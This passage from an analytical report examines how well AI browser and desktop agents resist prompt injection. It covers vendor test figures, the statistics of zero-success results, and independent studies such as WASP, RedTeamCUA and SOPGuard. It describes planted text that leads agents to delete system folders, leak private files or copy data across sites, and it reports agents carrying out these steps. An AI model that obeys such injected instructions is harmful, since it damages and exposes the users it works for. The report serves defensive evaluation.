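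Anthropic's tests of agents that operate a graphical desktop are smaller, with 14 scenarios and 200 attempts in each. VentureBeat reports that at least one attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them, which would correspond to 11 and 8 of the 14 scenarios. In its July 2026 card for Opus 5, Anthropic reported that attacks on Opus 4.8 with probes succeeded in 5.11% of attempts and in 8 of the 14 scenarios. The figures for Opus 5 were 0.25% and one scenario.

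A wrong setting distorted one of the desktop test results. In July, with the probes off, attacks on Opus 5 appeared to succeed about as often with thinking (0.54%) as without it (0.39%). Gray Swan later found that the runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking. After the setting was corrected, the September card reported a rate of 3.57% for Opus 5 without thinking.

### Whether Opus 5 solved the problem

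The Decoder reported the July result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. With auto mode on (Anthropic's name for the probes and the action check together), no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser environments, with ten attempts in each. According to the article, this result holds only with auto mode.

Auto mode accounts for much of this result. Claude Mythos 5 had an attack success rate of 29.7% when unprotected and also fell to zero with auto mode on. Opus 4.8 went from 31.5% unprotected to a single success in 1,290 attempts. Sonnet 5 had the lowest unprotected rate in the July test, at 0.93%. These are impressive results for the safeguards, but saying that Opus 5 solved the problem credits the model with what the surrounding software did.

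Zero successes also don't imply a true rate of zero. If attackers could break a fraction *p* of all browser scenarios within ten attempts, the chance of seeing no failures in 129 independent scenarios would be (1 − *p*)¹²⁹, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 2.3%. The result therefore rules out rates above about 2.3% with 95% confidence, but is compatible with a true rate of one scenario in fifty. Using all 1,290 attempts would give a tighter limit of about 0.23%, but ten attempts in the same environment are not independent tests. Opus 5 also scored zero in September's 110 environments. Even if the two sets had no environments in common, combining them would only lower the limit to about 1.2%.

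This calculation assumes that future attacks will resemble the tested ones, and the coding results are a reason to doubt that. According to Anthropic's September card, testers developed the browser attacks against Opus 4.7 and Anthropic then applied them to newer models, so Fable 5.1 never faced an attacker who was adapting to it. Anthropic described the July test as adaptive but did not state whether anyone had revised attacks with auto mode switched on. It would be much better evidence if someone spent weeks trying to get past auto mode and every attack still failed.

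The September card also describes a weakness caused by another safety feature, a classifier that can pass requests from Fable 5.1 to an older model when they appear to concern hacking or biology. Of the 29 attacks that succeeded against unprotected Fable 5.1, 21 came through such a handover, 20 of them against Opus 4.8. The only successful attack against Fable 5 with auto mode on also followed a handover to Opus 4.8. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all of them were in low-severity scenarios. But a user who picks the newer model may still be relying on the older one's resistance to attacks for part of a task.

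When Anthropic made its Chrome extension generally available, it wrote that prompt injection "remains a moving target". On its help page, it reports an attack success rate of under 0.08% for Opus 4.8 in internal tests, and warns that the risk "is not zero" because new attacks may fall outside what those tests covered. Anthropic strongly advises against using the extension to manage financial accounts, handle legal documents, process medical information or open work accounts with sensitive company data. It recommends a separate browser profile without access to such accounts, and tells users that they remain responsible for whatever Claude does in the browser, including purchases and messages.

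## Independent tests and attacks found on the live web

Independent researchers can test agents from several companies against the same attacks. Most use copies of real websites, where a misled agent can delete a project or leak a file without harming anyone.

### Starting the attacker's task and finishing it

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on copies of the code-hosting site GitLab and of a forum like Reddit. The attacker could post an issue or a comment, as any stranger can, but could not change the rest of the page. The paper combined 21 attacker goals, such as deleting the user's project, with harmless user requests and two ways of writing the injection, for 84 tests per agent.

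Each test had two scores. A language model read the record of the agent's actions and judged whether the agent had turned away from the user's request, and a program checked whether the site had ended up in the state the attacker wanted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, operating a desktop, turned away from the user's request in 54% of tests but finished the attacker's task in only 4%. For OpenAI's o1, the figures were 86% and 17%.

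Many of the agents that followed planted text then clicked on the wrong thing or drifted back to the user's request, which Evtimov and colleagues call "security through incompetence". The agents also did poorly on ordinary tasks, with o1 completing 21% of a set on the same two sites. Their failure to finish the attacker's task is therefore poor evidence that they resisted the attack.

All the models in WASP are now several generations old and their scores are out of date, but the gap between starting and finishing an attack still matters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet finished about one in fifteen of the attacks it started. If a later model were just as easy to divert but finished nine in ten, the attacker's success rate would rise from 4% to 48% without any improvement in the attacks.

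### Agents that no longer get lost

*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025), a project at Ohio State University, tests agents that operate a whole computer. It uses a virtual Linux computer with files, a command line and a browser that can open private copies of three websites: a forum, a chat service like Slack and a file-sharing service like Google Drive. A comment planted on the forum can therefore lead to damage on the desktop, and the researchers can reset the machine afterwards.

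In each test, a user asks the agent to look something up on one of the sites and act on it, for instance by installing a program. The planted text sits among genuine instructions and says an extra step must come first. That step might delete a system folder, stop a service or send a private file to the attacker. The 864 tests combine nine user requests, 24 attacker goals and four variations in wording.

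In the main round, Liao and colleagues started each agent on the page containing the planted text, so that an agent wouldn't appear safe just because it couldn't find the page. They ran each test three times and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once. GPT-4o attempted the attacker's task in 92.5% of tests and completed it in 66.2%. The computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 64.4% and completed 42.9%, and Operator attempted 14.1% and completed 7.6%. The gap between attempts and completions was widest on longer tasks. When the attacker wanted a private file posted on the forum, GPT-4o attempted the task in 88% of tests but never completed it.

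Operator's attack success rate was low mainly because it paused. The researchers counted an attack as blocked if it triggered Operator's injection detector or if Operator asked for confirmation during the attacker's task, assuming that the user would then step in. When a simulated user approved everything, the success rate rose to 30.9%. The pauses therefore prevented about three-quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, provided the user was paying attention.

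These scores are also out of date. Liao and colleagues have since run newer Claude models on 50 of the tests and required each agent to reach the planted text on its own.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Never reached the text | Failed to finish the attacker's task | Recognised the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 5 of 50 (10%) | 4 | 2 | 0 (checks stopped 33) |
| Operator, user approves everything | 21 of 50 (42%) | 11 | 2 | 0 |
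| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25 of 50 (50%) | 15 | 7 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 of 50 (48%) | 11 | 6 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 50 (60%) | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38 of 46 (83%) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 50 (50%) | 0 | 0 | 25 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet got lost or botched the attacker's task in 22 tests, and Opus 4.5 did so in three. Opus 4.6 never failed for lack of skill. In half the tests it recognised the attack and kept to the user's request, and in the other half it did what the attacker wanted. The earlier models' mistakes had sometimes protected users by accident, but with Opus 4.6 the result depended on whether the model noticed the attack.

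Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 had reported a very different result for desktop use. With extended thinking on and no added safeguards, Gray Swan's automated attacker never succeeded, even with 200 attempts per scenario. With thinking off, the attacker succeeded in 28.6% of scenarios. The choice of tests probably explains much of the gap between 0% and the 83% that Liao and colleagues found. They picked the 50 tests that had worked best against earlier agents, so their figure is a rate for hard cases. The users in their tests also ask the agent to find instructions online and carry them out, so an injected command in a list of installation steps looks much like what the user wanted.

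Additional defences did poorly on the same 50 tests. The best version of two detection tools caught 30% of the injections. When a system prompt warned the agent about planted instructions, attacks still succeeded nearly 50% of the time against both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Operator with the approving user. In the wider set of tests, attacks succeeded less often when the user's request was more specific, which supports OpenAI's advice to make requests specific.

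### What repeated attempts add

Gray Swan also collects attacks written by people. Its Agent Red Teaming test draws on a public arena where thousands of experts attack leading models. Gray Swan kept the attacks that had worked on several models and ran them against others. The agents in this test called software tools and did not browse the web.

The Decoder reports that a single strong attack against Opus 4.5 worked 4.7% of the time. The chance of at least one success was 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. Anthropic made two charts of the results, one for indirect injection alone and one that also included direct attacks and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). The Decoder's figures may come from either chart.

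If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 38% of the time (1 − 0.953¹⁰), and at least one of 100 would succeed about 99% of the time. The first estimate is close to Gray Swan's measurement, but the second is far too high. A simple model reproduces all three measurements by assuming that these attacks never succeed in 37% of scenarios and that each attempt has a 7.5% chance in the rest. It predicts success rates of 4.7%, 34% and 63% for one, ten and 100 attempts. Real scenarios surely don't divide so neatly, but Opus 4.6's desktop results show the same pattern.

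Claude models later did so well on this test that Anthropic dropped it. The replacement builds on a public competition run by Gray Swan, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. It has 28 new scenarios, covering coding, tool use and graphical desktops, and 1,130 attacks that had worked across several models. Anthropic reports that 0.2% of single attacks succeeded against Opus 5 without added safeguards, rising to 2.0% within 15 attempts. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 3.1% and 20.0%.

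The drop from 33.6% within ten attempts for Opus 4.5 to 2.0% within 15 for Opus 5 doesn't measure the progress between the two models, because the scenarios and the attacks both changed. Opus 4.8 scored 5.5% within 15 attempts on the newer test, which is a fairer baseline for Opus 5. Neither test focuses on browser agents, and both replay attacks that people had already found, so nobody was adapting the attacks to the model being tested.

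This work is also not fully independent. The competition paper has co-authors from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, as well as from British and American government institutes, and Anthropic published the scores for its own models.

### How far a successful injection could reach

Success rates don't measure how much an attacker gains. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) of the University of Washington assumed that some injections will succeed and examined what the browser would then allow. They tested seven agentic browsers in January and February 2026, using harmless pages on two domains.

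Much of the study concerns frames, which let a web page display a page from another site inside itself, such as an advertisement. The same-origin policy stops the two pages from reading each other, but Atlas in agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet could all read the contents of a frame from a different site. All four could also type into pages, so an attacker who controlled one of these agents could have it copy text from one site into a form on the other.

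Brave's Leo, Firefox's AI mode and Microsoft Edge with Copilot were safer largely because they did not read frames or act on pages, although Copilot freely read other open tabs. Claude for Chrome could do the most, since it could run its own code inside any page. Both it and Atlas read passwords that the page displayed as dots.

On Atlas, Roesner and Kohlbrenner used an outer page to steal text from a frame inside it, and a frame to steal text from the page around it. The second attack is more worrying because a malicious advertisement could sit in a frame on an otherwise trustworthy page, whereas sites that hold private data usually prevent other sites from framing them usefully.

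None of this measures how likely an injection is to succeed. To find out whether an agent would act on a page's text, the researchers asked it to do what the page instructed. Atlas complied and the other three refused. The researchers had not tried to write a sophisticated injection, so they don't treat the refusals as proof of safety. OpenAI declined their report because it did not include a complete injection attack. That objection is fair, but it doesn't change the main finding that in these four browsers, the barrier between sites was only as strong as the agent's resistance to injection.

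The paper recommends that users avoid agentic browsers for now. A summary that Roesner and Kohlbrenner updated in April 2026 advises only caution, particularly with Claude for Chrome.

### A same-origin policy for agents

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, counted how often agents leaked data from one site to another, then tried to prevent the leaks. In their main test, the agent handles private data on one site, such as a bank or a pharmacy. It then does an unrelated job on a second site, where an attacker has planted text asking for that data. Atlas, running GPT-5.5, entered exactly what the attacker wanted in 99 of 150 runs. On imitation Google Forms pages it did so in 29 of 30, perhaps because filling in a form normally involves entering personal details.

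Data sometimes leaked without an attacker. When a user asked the open-source browser BrowserOS to write a summary of a page in one of the page's text boxes, and the page contained a frame from another site, BrowserOS copied the frame's data into the box every time.

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy called SOPGuard, which labels each piece of text the agent reads with the site it came from. When the agent produces something new, such as a summary, SOPGuard has the model identify which labelled pieces went into it, then carries over their labels. Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the page's site. If they differ, it pauses and asks the user.

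SOPGuard, unlike the rule Trail of Bits proposed, checks only the text the agent is about to enter, so an agent could still compare prices at two shops.

Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard into BrowserOS, and leaks on their benchmark fell to zero. The agent did about as well on ordinary tasks as before but took between 2.07% and 5.79% longer. The extra model calls also make it more expensive to run.

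SOPGuard's zero leak rate doesn't count transfers that the user approves, so it leaves out people who click through warnings. SOPGuard also relies on the agent's own model to trace where text came from, and an attacker can try to mislead that model. When Wang and colleagues wrote injections to do this, the leak rate rose slightly, and they accept that stronger attacks may exist. Attacks that stay within one site are outside SOPGuard's scope. In OpenAI's resignation example, the agent reads the planted email and sends the letter from the same mail site, so the labels would match.

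None of the five classifiers tested for detecting planted text had both few misses and few false alarms. WebSentinel missed at most 1% of pages with planted text but flagged between 6% and 44% of clean pages, depending on the website. OpenAI's monitor for Operator raised far fewer false alarms in OpenAI's own test, so the false-alarm rate seems to depend heavily on the detector and the pages chosen.

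### From planted text to victims

All these researchers planted the attacks themselves, so their tests don't measure how often an agent encounters one on the open web. Real attackers have a harder job in some ways. Anthropic points out that they don't know how their target has set up the agent, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. They also have to guess what the user will ask for, whereas Liao and colleagues matched the planted text to the request. But an attacker can put the same text on thousands of pages and wait for an agent to read it.

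A crawl of public pages can count planted instructions and so show that people are attempting prompt injection, but it can't count victims. For someone to lose anything, an agent has to open the page, follow the text and have access to something worth taking. Some planted text may be a joke or a researcher's test, and some is only meant to get its author a favourable assessment, like the hidden line in David C's example of a CV. A public crawl also misses instructions planted in private inboxes and shared documents.

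A lack of reported losses would be weak evidence of safety, especially for harms that victims don't notice or can't trace to an agent. People notice deleted emails or a resignation they never wrote. But a real victim of Rehberger's attack on Operator, which leaked a private email address, would probably never find out, or would blame an ordinary data breach for the spam. An account stolen through a leaked login code looks much like one stolen by phishing. Vendors are more likely to find such cases if they keep records of what their agents read and did. The lack of reports does count as evidence against harm on a very large scale, because banks would have noticed if one planted page had emptied thousands of accounts.
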